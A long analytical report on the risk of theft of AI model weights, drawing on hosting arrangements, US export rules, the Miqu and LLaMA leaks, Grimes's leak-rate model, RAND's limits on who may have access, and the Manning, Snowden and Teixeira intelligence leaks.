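A new partner brings its own employees, whom the developer did not hire and usually cannot vet. It also brings its own security practices, which the developer can influence only through a contract and occasional audits.

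Nevo's main example of a risk that comes through another firm was the SolarWinds hack. Attackers, whom he described as a Russian espionage group, hid a backdoor in updates to software that SolarWinds sold to other organisations. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the attackers exploited more than 200 of them. By one estimate, they had undetected access for about 14 months. Nevo concluded that a company has to apply its own security standards to every organisation with any access to its systems. A partner that runs replicas gets much more access than most suppliers.

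The partner also has less to lose than the developer if the weights leak. The developer loses most of the weights' value, while the partner loses some reputation and perhaps pays damages up to a contractual limit. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI models of their own, so each competes with some of the developers whose models it hosts. A large cloud provider still depends on customers trusting it with their secrets, whereas a bank or hospital that runs a model on its own premises has no hosting business to lose.

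To separate the effects of adding partners and adding regions, suppose each partner's central systems and staff carry a yearly theft risk of 0.3 per cent, and each region adds 0.05 per cent. The yearly risk is then about 0.55 per cent with one partner in five regions, and about 1.7 per cent with five partners in one region each. On these invented figures, a developer that needs more locations should ask its existing partner first. It should look for a new partner instead if the existing one can only offer a new location in a country whose government has, say, a 1 per cent chance each year of forcing access to the weights.

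### Four ways to host a model

These risks can combine in four common arrangements. The table shows who controls the machines in each and what the developer can do if it suspects a leak.

| Arrangement | Who controls the building | Who administers the nodes | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own data centre | Developer | Developer | Read all logs, wipe any node |
| Rented cloud | Cloud provider | Developer, with the provider controlling the hardware | Read its own logs, delete its copies, ask about the provider's staff |
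| Cloud provider resells the model | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Ask the provider to investigate or delete |
| On the customer's premises | Customer | Customer | Rely on the contract |

A developer that runs its own data centre does not have to rely on a partner, but this does not necessarily remove the risk of theft. A young AI company may guard a building less well than a cloud provider with twenty years of experience, and it still depends on contractors and hardware suppliers. However, the developer can monitor the whole site and respond immediately.

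In a rented cloud, the developer installs the serving software and decides which of its engineers may log in. The provider's staff control the hardware and usually the software layer that divides machines among customers. Nevo warned that customers who share a server can sometimes infer what a neighbour's program is doing from how it uses shared resources. Renting whole machines removes that problem.

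Amazon's Bedrock is an example of reselling. The developer can no longer see for itself who accesses the weights, but one partner can serve thousands of customers without giving any of them a copy.

Installing the model at customers' sites makes each customer a partner. Suppose each one carries a 0.5 per cent risk of theft per year, which would be optimistic for many firms. With twenty such customers, the combined yearly risk is 9.5 per cent, whereas one cloud provider with the same 0.5 per cent risk could serve all twenty. Some customers will only accept an on-site installation, because they work on isolated networks or cannot let their data leave the building. Confidential computing on the customers' machines would reduce the extra risk, if it works.

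### Government rules on where weights may go

The United States briefly had a rule that would have limited these choices. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the country's export controls, published the AI Diffusion Rule. It placed new controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models under a new export category, 4E091. The category covered models trained with 10^26 or more computing operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. Models whose weights anyone could download were exempt, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*.

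Under the rule, companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to any other country or transfer them within one, and BIS would have applied a presumption of refusal, LexBlog reported. The rule made exceptions for approved users and low-risk destinations that met security conditions, and set further conditions for storing weights in riskier places. Opening a region abroad would have counted as an export, and giving a copy to another firm in the same country as a transfer, so the government would have had a say over both.

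In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS also warned cloud providers about helping firms headquartered outside a list of approved countries to train models in this category. Because weights are digital, BIS saw a substantial risk that they would end up in a place that required a licence. The provider could then be held partly responsible.

The weights control never had much practical effect. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would publish a replacement, as Nextgov reported in *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months. On 19 November 2026 a new rule removed most of it, including category 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

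The new rule requires suppliers to get a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the main aim as stopping Chinese companies from renting American computing power in third countries. BIS may lack the legal authority for some of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to grant such powers, which has not become law.

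The rule could still influence where weights end up. It requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients with American headquarters or an American parent company if the supplier reports to BIS every month. This favours new regions over new partners, because an American developer can build its own site in Singapore, or use one run by an American cloud provider, more easily than it can equip a Singaporean partner. But with 4E091 gone, the United States has no export category written specifically for model weights, and companies and their customers mostly decide where to keep them.

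### The Miqu leak

On about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a language model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. An anonymous user posted a link to it on the message board 4chan the same day, as VentureBeat reported. The "70b" stood for 70 billion parameters. The upload page, miqudev's *miqu-1-70b*, lists three versions of the model, each quantized to a different degree:

| Version | File size | Average bits per parameter |
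|---|---|---|
| q2_K | 25.5 GB | 3.0 |
| q4_k_m | 41.4 GB | 4.8 |
| q5_K_M | 48.8 GB | 5.7 |

The last column divides each file's size by 69 billion parameters, the more exact count that Featherless gives in *miqu-1-70b-sf*. At 16 bits per parameter, the model would be 138 GB. Any of the three files would fit on a cheap USB stick, and all are much smaller than the 2 TB model in the earlier examples.

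Users quickly suspected Mistral, a French AI company. The uploader's instructions specified the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and some guessed that "miqu" was short for "Mistral quantized". According to Dataconomy (2024), one user said he was certain it was Mistral Medium, which Mistral sold only as an online service, because the two gave identically worded answers even in Russian.

On 31 January Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed much of this on X. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had "distributed quite openly". Mistral had built it by retraining Llama 2, Meta's published model, to start working quickly with a few selected customers. The main training had finished on the day Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, about four months before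 the leak.

The model was old by Mistral's standards but still very good. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that in users' first tests it usually matched or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published, and in some it beat Mistral Medium. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, it came close to OpenAI's GPT-4, then widely considered the strongest model. These were quick tests by enthusiasts and may have favoured the model's strengths.

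A user called 152334H converted the largest of the three files back to 16 bits, a format that more software can use, though the conversion cannot restore the precision that quantization removed. Featherless, a hosting company, lists the converted copy's scores as 75.49 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions across many subjects, and 67.70 per cent on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. The copy averaged 76.59 on a public leaderboard's set of tests. Without scores for Mistral's unquantized original, nobody outside the company can tell how much quantization reduced the model's performance.

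Mistral apparently made no attempt to have the files removed. Mensch instead proposed an edit to the description on Hugging Face, titled "Might consider attribution", and miqudev's page shows that the edit was added to the leaked repository. All three files were still available in April 2025, more than a year later. By then, other people had built on them. Hugging Face's *miquliz 120b GGUF* describes a larger model that alternates blocks of layers from the leaked weights with blocks from another model. The page credits both Mistral's "unreleased" original and the leaked copy, and was still online in August 2026.

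### What the watermark did

Mensch knew that the leaked version was watermarked and that it came from a customer's employee, but he did not say that the watermark had revealed the source. It could have identified the customer if each customer's copy had its own mark, but it could have identified the employee only if that person had an individual copy. Mistral may instead have recognised the version it had given a particular customer, or somebody may have confessed.

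The watermark did not prevent the leak or stop people from running, converting and merging the weights. It might have deterred an employee who knew about it and feared the consequences, but this one either did not know or was not worried. Mensch's relaxed response probably did little to discourage future leakers.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta's leak, ten months earlier, had followed a similar course. In February 2023 the company announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, and approved applications case by case, as Vice reported in *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Approved researchers received the weight files and could copy them.

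On Friday 3 March, about a week after the announcement, somebody posted a torrent link on 4chan. People who download a torrent pass pieces of it on to others, so there is no central server to shut down. At 16 bits per parameter, all four models would total about 236 GB. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described LLaMA as the most powerful language model available to the public at the time.

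Somebody also suggested adding the torrent link to Meta's project page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Meta did not deny the leak, but acknowledged that some people had tried to get round the approval process and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. It also sent takedown requests, and one user's copy on GitHub went offline. The torrent was still working days later, according to Analytics India Magazine.

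The same magazine reported that the person who leaked LLaMA had left in a unique identifier that Meta had added to the files to trace leakers. Meta took no visible action against anyone at the time. If the report is right, Meta could have worked out whose copy had leaked, although that copy might have been stolen from an honest researcher.

In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023). They called the leak regrettable but predictable. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what safeguards it had used, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model through an API or on machines Meta controlled. Either would have let them study the model's behaviour without holding a copy, although some research needs direct access to the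 weights.

Estimating a leak rate requires knowing how many people had access. If Meta had approved 1,000 researchers and each had held the weights for a week, they would have had about 19 person-years of access before the first public leak. With 10,000 researchers, it would be about 190. At those rates, if 50 employees of a customer held files under equally loose conditions, the average wait for a leak would be between five months and four years. A single leak is very weak evidence for a rate, so the true figure could lie well outside that range.

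### No confirmed theft from a fleet

No confirmed theft of weights from a leading closed model's fleet appears to have become public in 2026 or earlier. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room, as The Times of Israel reported in *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). The charge is unproven, and the alleged target was conversations rather than weights. OpenAI said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

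Both known leaks came from people outside the developer who had been given complete files. Miqu leaked after going to only a few selected customers, while no theft has been confirmed from the fleets of many replicas that developers run to answer users. This is some evidence that giving files to outsiders is riskier than serving the model from the developer's own machines.

These leaks are limited evidence because neither Meta nor Mistral guarded its weights as a secret. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Meta was giving LLaMA to almost anyone who asked and had planned to publish it anyway, and that Mistral was also fairly lax. He did not consider either leak the kind of event that RAND's report was about. A developer that let a customer run its best model on site would presumably impose stricter terms, and the customer's staff would have more to lose. The two cases therefore can't be used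 to estimate the yearly risk from such a partner.

Public leaks are also the easiest to notice. Someone who posts weights on 4chan wants people to find them, whereas an intelligence service that stole a model would run it secretly on its own machines. If there had been ten such thefts, each with a 1 in 10 chance of becoming known, there would still be a 35 per cent chance that the public knew of none. The victim might not know either, as the 14 months of undetected access in the SolarWinds case suggest.

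The Miqu and LLaMA leaks are therefore a reason for a developer to count every outside organisation that holds readable files as a separate and substantial risk. The absence of publicly known thefts from fleets does not show that the developer's own replicas are safe from a capable state.

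## How risk grows with the number of people who have access

An employee of one customer leaked Miqu without any hacking, because they already had the file. Anyone with operational access to a model's weights could do something similar, and a thief could take over any of their accounts. These people add the term sm to the formula for exposure, where m is the number of people with access and s is the yearly rate of theft per person. Both numbers are hard to estimate. The count m depends on which permissions count as access, and one of the few published attempts to estimate a rate like s comes from a study of conspiracy theories.

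### Who counts as having access

RAND uses the term "sensitive interactions" for direct access to the weights, for code that can access them, and for any code or settings that affect the system's security. This is much broader than permission to open the file:

| Kind of access | Who typically has it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | Researchers who test or adapt the model | Opening the complete file |
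| Copying the weights | Release engineers | Creating a new copy somewhere else |
| Changing code that touches the weights | Developers of the serving software | Altering what a program with read permission does |
| Administering hosts | Infrastructure engineers, a partner's staff | Reading a machine's disks and memory |
| Physical entry | Technicians, guards, cleaners | Removing hardware or attaching a device |
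| Emergency ("break glass") rights | Engineers on call | Skipping the usual approvals during an outage |

Engineers who can change a program that has permission to read the weights can use that permission themselves. RAND points out that such a program can leak the weights without copying the whole file. If it returns a single weight on request, someone who runs it often enough will eventually have them all.

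People other than technicians can get near the machines. RAND describes attackers who posed as overnight janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London and installed devices that record what people type. Any service with access to the right room, including cleaning and maintenance, gives attackers the same opportunity.

Emergency rights are the easiest to overlook when counting who has access. If a service fails at night, an on-call engineer may be able to become an administrator immediately and explain why later. Suppose 12 people administer the machines every day and another 40 on the on-call rota could do so in an emergency. Then 52 people could reach the weights, though a count of daily administrators would include only 12. At SL3, RAND warns against any feature that lets people force a change through without the required second approval. At SL5, it would prioritize security over availability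 to the point that engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault.

### Theft by staff and theft through staff

The rate s is the sum of two rates, one for people who decide to steal the weights and one for people whom a thief tricks, threatens or hacks.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a proposal for what AI companies should report about the models they use themselves, lists grievances, misguided ideology and work for a foreign power among insiders' motives. An insider may also help a thief whose motive is different from their own. RAND explains that recruiters for an intelligence service can pretend to be anyone, so they can choose a story that suits the employee. For example, an employee who thinks the company is too secretive might hear from someone claiming to campaign for openness. The recruiter may first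 ask for a small favour, such as copying one harmless file, and then threaten to report the employee for it.

Some insiders take a job intending to steal. RAND calls this candidate placement and notes that a state can train one agent for many companies, since the companies look for similar people. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that North Korean operatives have obtained IT jobs in the United States with stolen identities and AI-generated images, and that the background checks most technology companies buy are not good enough to stop such schemes. Fast-growing companies have more chances to hire the wrong person. According to Palazzolo (2026), Anthropic grew from roughly 300 employees in December 2023 to around 3,000 in May 2026, a net gain of about 90 people a month, although many of them will have no access to weights.

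RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people who mean no harm. The breach of LastPass, the password manager company, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee had not installed the update.

The number of people with access matters a great deal when a thief can try them all at once. If each person has a 2 per cent chance of entering their password on a convincing fake login page, a thief who writes to 20 people has a 33 per cent chance of getting at least one password. With 100 people, the chance is 87 per cent. RAND's SL2 benchmark requires a hardware security key, a small physical device, for every sensitive interaction, so a stolen password alone would not be enough.

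*AI Security Priorities* warns that a single compromised insider could take years of research in minutes. Weights could be taken that quickly only over a fast connection with no limit on what leaves the building. A 2 TB file takes about 27 minutes to send at 10 gigabits a second and nearly four and a half hours at 1 gigabit a second.

RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on convicted employees who had taken data. In almost 40 per cent of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. In the rest, apparently nobody had, and the report could not include thieves who were never caught.

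### Grimes's model of shared secrets

The physicist's approach to this problem is to treat each person as a small, constant source of risk. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, did this to test whether large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed secret. He assumed that N people know a secret, that each has a probability p of revealing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident, and that one leak is enough to expose it. If N stays constant, the probability L that the secret is out after t years is:

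φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

L = 1 − e^(−tφ)

Here φ (phi) is the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a given year, and Grimes used it as the yearly rate of leaks.

To estimate p, he took three exposed secrets and assumed that each had at least a 50 per cent chance of coming out by the time it did. The first was the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, which the contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee experiment, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis. The third was a scandal over unreliable forensic tests at the FBI.

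| Case | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee experiment | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

For PRISM, a 50 per cent chance over six years means that φ is ln 2 ÷ 6, or 11.6 per cent a year. Spread over 30,000 people, that is about 4 in a million each. Grimes used this lowest rate for his predictions to give the conspirators the best possible chance.

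At the lowest rate, a secret known to 1,000 staff has a 0.4 per cent chance of leaking within a year. At the FBI rate, which is 60 times as high, the chance is 19.5 per cent by Grimes's formula and about 22 per cent by the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^N:

| People with access | Chance of a leak in a year, lowest rate | Chance of a leak in a year, FBI rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.008% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 2.4% |
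| 1,000 | 0.4% | 22% |
| 3,000 | 1.2% | 52% |

The two formulas differ because Grimes used a probability as a yearly rate without converting it. A probability cannot exceed 1, so his rate can't either, and even a secret shared by the whole world would have only a 63 per cent chance of leaking within a year. The error hardly matters for small groups. For the 411,000 people he assumed a faked moon landing would have involved, his formula gives 3.7 years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure, whereas adding up the individual rates gives about 1.8 years.

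Grimes also calculated how many people can share a secret while keeping the chance of exposure below 5 per cent. At his lowest rate, 2,531 people can share it for five years, 1,257 for ten or 125 for a hundred. Each of these comes to roughly 12,500 person-years, so the risk depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of years, just as it does for copies and copy-years. At the FBI rate, the limit is only about 210 person-years, which 100 people would reach in just over two years.

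### The dispute over the mathematics

nmrqip (2016), a reader commenting on the journal's website under the title *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, found an error in how Grimes treated groups that shrink. His curves for such groups rose and then fell, as though a secret that was probably out could become safe again. In medical terms, the comment said, dead patients were springing back to life.

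That March, Grimes published a *Correction* that replaces tφ with the sum of φ over the whole period. The change matters when a company reduces access, for example by cutting the number of people who can reach its weights from 500 to 50. The original formula would show the total probability of theft falling, which is wrong because the cut can't undo thefts that have already happened. With the corrected formula, the total keeps rising, but more slowly.

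His main results assumed a constant number of people, so the error did not affect them. Chris Bauch, the editor who had handled the paper, defended it for that reason and added that three estimates of p were better than none. The economist Richard Tol replied that three were too few to support any conclusion. Robbins (2017) agreed in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that the error changed little, but thought the paper was still a standard probability curve with improbable assumptions plugged into it.

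### How uncertain the rates are

All three secrets came out. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objected that nobody knows how many others stayed secret, so a rate based only on exposed secrets may be too high. Grimes acknowledged this possibility but thought his other assumptions more than made up for it.

Those assumptions concern the number of people who knew. The 30,000 for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff, and the 6,700 for Tuskegee comes from the Public Health Service's recent officer numbers, although a much smaller division ran the experiment. Grimes chose large numbers because they make each person look more discreet. Robbins thought that only hundreds of people, or even tens, might have known about PRISM. If 300 people knew, the rate would be about 410 in a million, a hundred times Grimes's figure.

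In the FBI case, such choices can change the estimated rate by a factor of about 200. Grimes counted 500 people over six years, but noted that only 28 agents were involved in the discredited hair analysis. Counting only those 28 gives a rate of about 4,400 in a million. He also noted that counting from the laboratory's foundation in 1932 would lower the rate to 21 in a million. For 1,000 staff, the chance of a leak within a year would be 2 per cent at the lower rate and 99 per cent at the higher.

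Hagen also objected to counting only 25 years for Tuskegee. Grimes started counting from 1947 because he thought the study became unethical once penicillin was available, but the deception began in 1932. Counting all 40 years lowers the rate to 2.6 in a million, a small change compared with the others.

Real people also differ from one another, and the same person's risk changes over time. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes calls the process memoryless, so someone who has kept quiet for ten years is as likely to leak next year as someone who learned the secret yesterday. But an employee who has just lost a promotion or run up debts may be a much greater risk than before. This is why RAND's SL3 includes screening people with access to weights every six months, not only when they join. Hagen argued that the way an organisation divides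 up knowledge and the professionalism of its members matter as well as its size.

### Telling a secret and taking a file

A whistleblower may feel morally obliged to expose wrongdoing and can start by calling a journalist. Someone stealing weights has to get terabytes past the company's controls and usually has no such moral reason, though a buyer might offer a great deal of money. Grimes's rates are therefore a better guide to how often staff give away research ideas, which RAND noted can leak in conversation, than to how often they steal weights.

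His model assumes that a single leak is enough. This assumption fits weights better than conspiracies, because a thief can use stolen weights without having to convince anyone. Hagen pointed out that one leak is often not enough to expose a secret, because the public may ignore or disbelieve the person who reveals it. Peter Buxtun, for example, tried several times to expose the Tuskegee experiment before anyone acted.

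The model is therefore useful mainly for showing how risk grows with the number of people who have access. If their decisions are independent and the risk is small, doubling that number doubles the chance that one of them will steal the weights. The model gives almost no information about how large that chance is for an AI company.

### How many people RAND would allow

RAND's SL3 benchmark sets three limits on the number of people with flexible access to the weights:

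| Type of access | Maximum number of people |
|---|---|
| Running any code on the weights, with a cap on how much output leaves the system | 100 |
| Working directly with the weights on an isolated network | 50 |
| Making copies of the weights | 20 |

These limits exclude customers and staff who only send the model questions, technicians who enter data centres, and developers who can change sensitive code. For the developers, RAND relies on approval by at least two people instead of a maximum number. Everyone with access has to renew their permissions periodically.

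A cap on each person's output gives less protection as more people have access. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could receive 1 GB of output a month. At that rate, one person would need about 167 years to remove a 2 TB model, but 100 people, or a thief who controlled all their accounts, would need 20 months. RAND also suggests capping total output at, for example, less than 1 per cent of the model's size a year. For a 2 TB model, that is less than 20 GB, and two researchers using their full quotas would exceed it. A company with 100 such researchers would therefore have to give them smaller quotas or accept a higher total. RAND also recommends a firm limit on the number of accounts with a quota.

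The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how far companies should reduce the number of people authorised to access model weights. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless that number falls drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a reduction unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

Limiting access to the low tens of people reduces the chance that one of them is a spy. The AI 2027 security supplement assumes that about 0.5 per cent of privileged staff are compromised. If that rate applied to people with access to weights, a group of 1,000 would almost certainly include at least one spy, while the chance would be 39 per cent for a group of 100 and about 10 per cent for a group of 20. A smaller group is also cheaper to screen. Checks every six months would total 2,000 a year for 1,000 people and 40 for 20 people.

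The argument against limiting access to 20 people is that the work requires more. Keeping one engineer on duty at all hours takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness, so 20 people could cover only four such posts for an entire fleet. Researchers would also lose time. RAND notes that many existing tools, including popular software for debugging and for studying models' internals, give users the full weights and so would not meet its SL3 rules.

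A smaller group also does less to stop a thief who picks one person and concentrates on them. Suppose each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding to steal the weights in a year, and outside thieves make four attempts a year to trick or coerce whoever seems easiest, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of success. These figures are invented:

| People with access | Theft by staff | Theft through staff | Total |
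|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Cutting the number of people with access from 1,000 to 100 removes most of the risk. Cutting it from 100 to 20 removes another 0.8 percentage points. Most of the remaining risk then comes from outside thieves, whom a further cut would not stop. If the 20 remaining people were also better trained and protected than average, the outside risk would fall as well.

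RAND says better interfaces can ease much of this conflict. If researchers can do most of their work through a tool that never shows them the weights, the company can give fewer people direct access without stopping research. Limiting access to the low tens of people is therefore more realistic for permission to read or copy the file than for all kinds of access combined.

### What companies have disclosed

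No leading developer appears to have published how many of its staff can access its weights, a figure that Senators Banks and Grassley asked for. A company's total headcount, such as Anthropic's 3,000, gives only an upper limit on how many of its own employees have access, and it leaves out the staff of its cloud providers.

Companies have said more about which insiders they expect to stop. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's scaling policy, from 2025, covered ordinary employees but excluded "sophisticated insiders", who included anyone with standing access to systems that process the weights and anyone who could request temporary access. The number of these people matters most. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* says that even leading developers have acknowledged that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.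 According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to securing their weights against insider threats, while others have made no public security commitments.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that companies give most of their evidence on insider threats to regulators in confidence, because a malicious insider could exploit the details. This is a good reason to keep monitoring methods confidential, but a weaker reason to withhold the number of people with each kind of access, since those numbers would not tell a thief whom to recruit.

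## Leaks of classified intelligence and the breadth of clearance

The US government publishes how many people hold security clearances, a kind of headcount that AI developers keep private. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, reported that 4,243,937 people were eligible for access to classified information on 1 October 2019 (*Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*, 2020). Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira each held a clearance and leaked enough secrets to become known worldwide. Official investigators and courts have documented their cases in detail, which gives a second way to estimate s, the yearly rate at which one person with access steals something.

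### Who can see classified information

A security clearance is the government's decision, after a background check, that a person may see secrets up to a given level, the highest being Top Secret. The "need to know" rule is supposed to limit that person to the secrets their work requires. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence distinguishes people who are eligible for access from those "in access", whom officials have briefed and allowed to see classified material. In 2019 about 2.95 million people were in access, 1.25 million of them at Top Secret.

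In October 2012, 4.9 million people were eligible for access to classified information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*. The total reached 5.1 million the next year and fell to just over 4 million by 2016 (Federation of American Scientists, 2018). It has since risen to roughly 5.5 million, according to the recruitment site ClearanceJobs, which used Defense Department data from early fiscal year 2026. By those figures, only 2.2 to 2.4 million people currently have access, a number that has hardly changed for several years.

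A person's network access determines what they can copy more than their clearance does. SIPRNet carries information up to Secret, and JWICS carries Top Secret intelligence. About 220,000 computers could reach SIPRNet in 2011, according to an account of Senate testimony reposted by Vulners. Several people may share one computer, and ODNI's report does not give the number of users for either network.

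### Manning, 2010

Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, arrived at a base in Iraq on 11 October 2009, according to an Army appeals court opinion published by FindLaw. The U.S. Army (2011) charged her with taking a database of more than 380,000 records on Iraq between about 31 December and 5 January, less than three months after she arrived. She also took about 250,000 State Department cables, the messages that embassies exchange with Washington. SIPRNet gave her access to both, although an analyst in a combat brigade needed reports about Iraq and had little use for most embassy cables.

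Chelsea Manning apparently carried files out on CDs, as Serbu reported for Federal News Network. According to The Black Vault, she then confided in an online acquaintance, Adrian Lamo, who told Army counterintelligence, and the Army arrested her in May 2010. The arrest came nearly five months after the first copying in the charges and depended on a tip from outside the Army.

A supervisor testified at Manning's court-martial that he had written memos about her unstable behaviour but had not passed them to senior officers. Training had not prevented the leaks either. In June 2008 Manning had prepared a slide show on security in which she advised against posting sensitive information on the internet.

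She could have taken many more cables if the State Department had put them all on SIPRNet. It posted about 250,000 there and sent 2.4 million through other systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (2011). Keeping the 2.4 million off the shared network protected about 90 per cent of the total.

### Snowden, 2013

Much of the official account of Snowden's copying comes from the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016). The committee's staff disapproved of Snowden and did not interview him or his colleagues directly. Snowden has said he wanted the public to know about surveillance, but the committee denied that he was a whistleblower and found no evidence that he had raised concerns about legality through official channels.

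Snowden worked for a contractor as a systems administrator at an NSA site in Hawaii, where his job included moving large numbers of files between servers. He started copying documents in bulk on 12 July 2012, about three and a half months after moving there. By the official estimate, he removed 1.5 million documents from JWICS and the NSA's internal network. He used his administrator rights to search other employees' personal storage, and he persuaded several colleagues to give him their login credentials. He took the files out of the building on removable media.

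In March 2013 he moved to an analyst's job with another contractor, which gave him access to more documents. He kept returning to his old office after hours to copy them. He told his supervisor that he needed medical leave, and on 19 May he flew to Hong Kong. His employer started looking for him on 3 June, and the first newspaper story appeared two days later, nearly 11 months after the bulk copying began.

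Snowden's copying set off no alerts for abnormal traffic, because moving large amounts of data was part of his job. A fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's network storage was unusually full and asked him about it. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties, and no one pursued the matter further.

There had been earlier warnings about Snowden. When he worked for the CIA, his supervisor recorded six counselling sessions in roughly six months about his behaviour. Investigators who renewed his clearance in 2011 never spoke to his CIA supervisors. In June 2012, a few weeks before he started the bulk copying, an NSA manager rebuked him over an angry email.

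### Teixeira, 2023

Teixeira maintained computer systems for an intelligence wing of the Air National Guard in Massachusetts. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) found that he had access to JWICS so that he could keep it running, and that this work did not require him to read intelligence. On some night shifts he was one of three people in the facility. Their main duties were to check the heating and air conditioning and answer the phones, and nobody monitored what they printed.

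The FBI believed that he began posting classified information in an online chat group as early as February 2022, about four months after he started full-time duty. At first he typed out paragraphs of text, but later he took documents home, photographed them and posted the pictures. Prosecutors said that he had accessed hundreds of classified documents, far fewer than in the other two cases. The FBI arrested him on 13 April 2023, about 14 months after the first posts, and he later pleaded guilty.

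In the summer of 2022 a colleague noticed him reading intelligence, and in September another saw him copying some of it onto a note. His supervisors told him to stop. In October he asked such detailed questions at a briefing that they again ordered him to stop, and in January 2023 a colleague caught him reading intelligence once more. The unit told security officials only after that, and its report greatly understated the facts. The inspector general found that three people had deliberately withheld what they knew, and that some in the unit feared security officials might "overreact". A full report could have ended the leak several months earlier.

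### Administrators who can read what they maintain

Snowden and Teixeira were both technical support staff, although Snowden became an analyst near the end. If support staff made up a tenth of cleared people, a figure assumed for illustration, and were no more likely to leak than others, the chance of finding at least two among three leakers would be about 3 per cent. The real share is unknown, and these three cases were chosen because they were famous, so the calculation proves little. It is clearer how support staff get the opportunity to leak. People who maintain a system usually need broad rights over it, and those rights also let them read the data stored there unless the system separates maintenance from read access.

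The administrators of an inference fleet likewise need to restart nodes and replace software, but they don't need to read the weights. Manning's case shows that removing administrators' read access would not be enough to prevent leaks, because she was an analyst whose job was to read intelligence.

All three also began leaking within about four months of starting the post they leaked from. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Snowden had done similar work at other NSA sites for years. If the pattern is real, it conflicts with Grimes's assumption that each person's yearly risk is constant, and a developer that hires quickly would face more risk than a stable one with the same number of staff.

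The missed warnings look obvious partly because investigators went back to find them. The government now checks cleared people continuously, and the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives an average of 1.13 new alerts worth acting on per hundred people each quarter. Across 4 million people, that would be about 45,000 alerts a quarter, nearly all of them about people who will never leak anything. At the same rate, a company where 1,000 people have access to the weights would get about 11, few enough to investigate each one properly.

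### Sharing and the need to know

American agencies deliberately shared intelligence more widely after the attacks of September 2001, when many in Washington concluded that agencies had kept too much from one another. The Defense Department put information on shared networks so that soldiers could access any database. After the website WikiLeaks published Manning's files, Thomas Ferguson, a senior defence intelligence official, told senators in 2011 that "we took a risk" (Route Fifty, *DOD need for info-sharing speed backfired with WikiLeaks*, 2011).

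After her arrest, the department stopped 88 per cent of the computers on its secret network from writing to removable media, according to Serbu. The other 12 per cent, about 26,000 machines if the total was 220,000, were at designated kiosks where copying required two people. The State Department moved its cable database from SIPRNet to JWICS, according to emptywheel's *One Year After Collateral Murder Release*. People cleared only for Secret lost access to the cables, including some who may have had good reason to read them.

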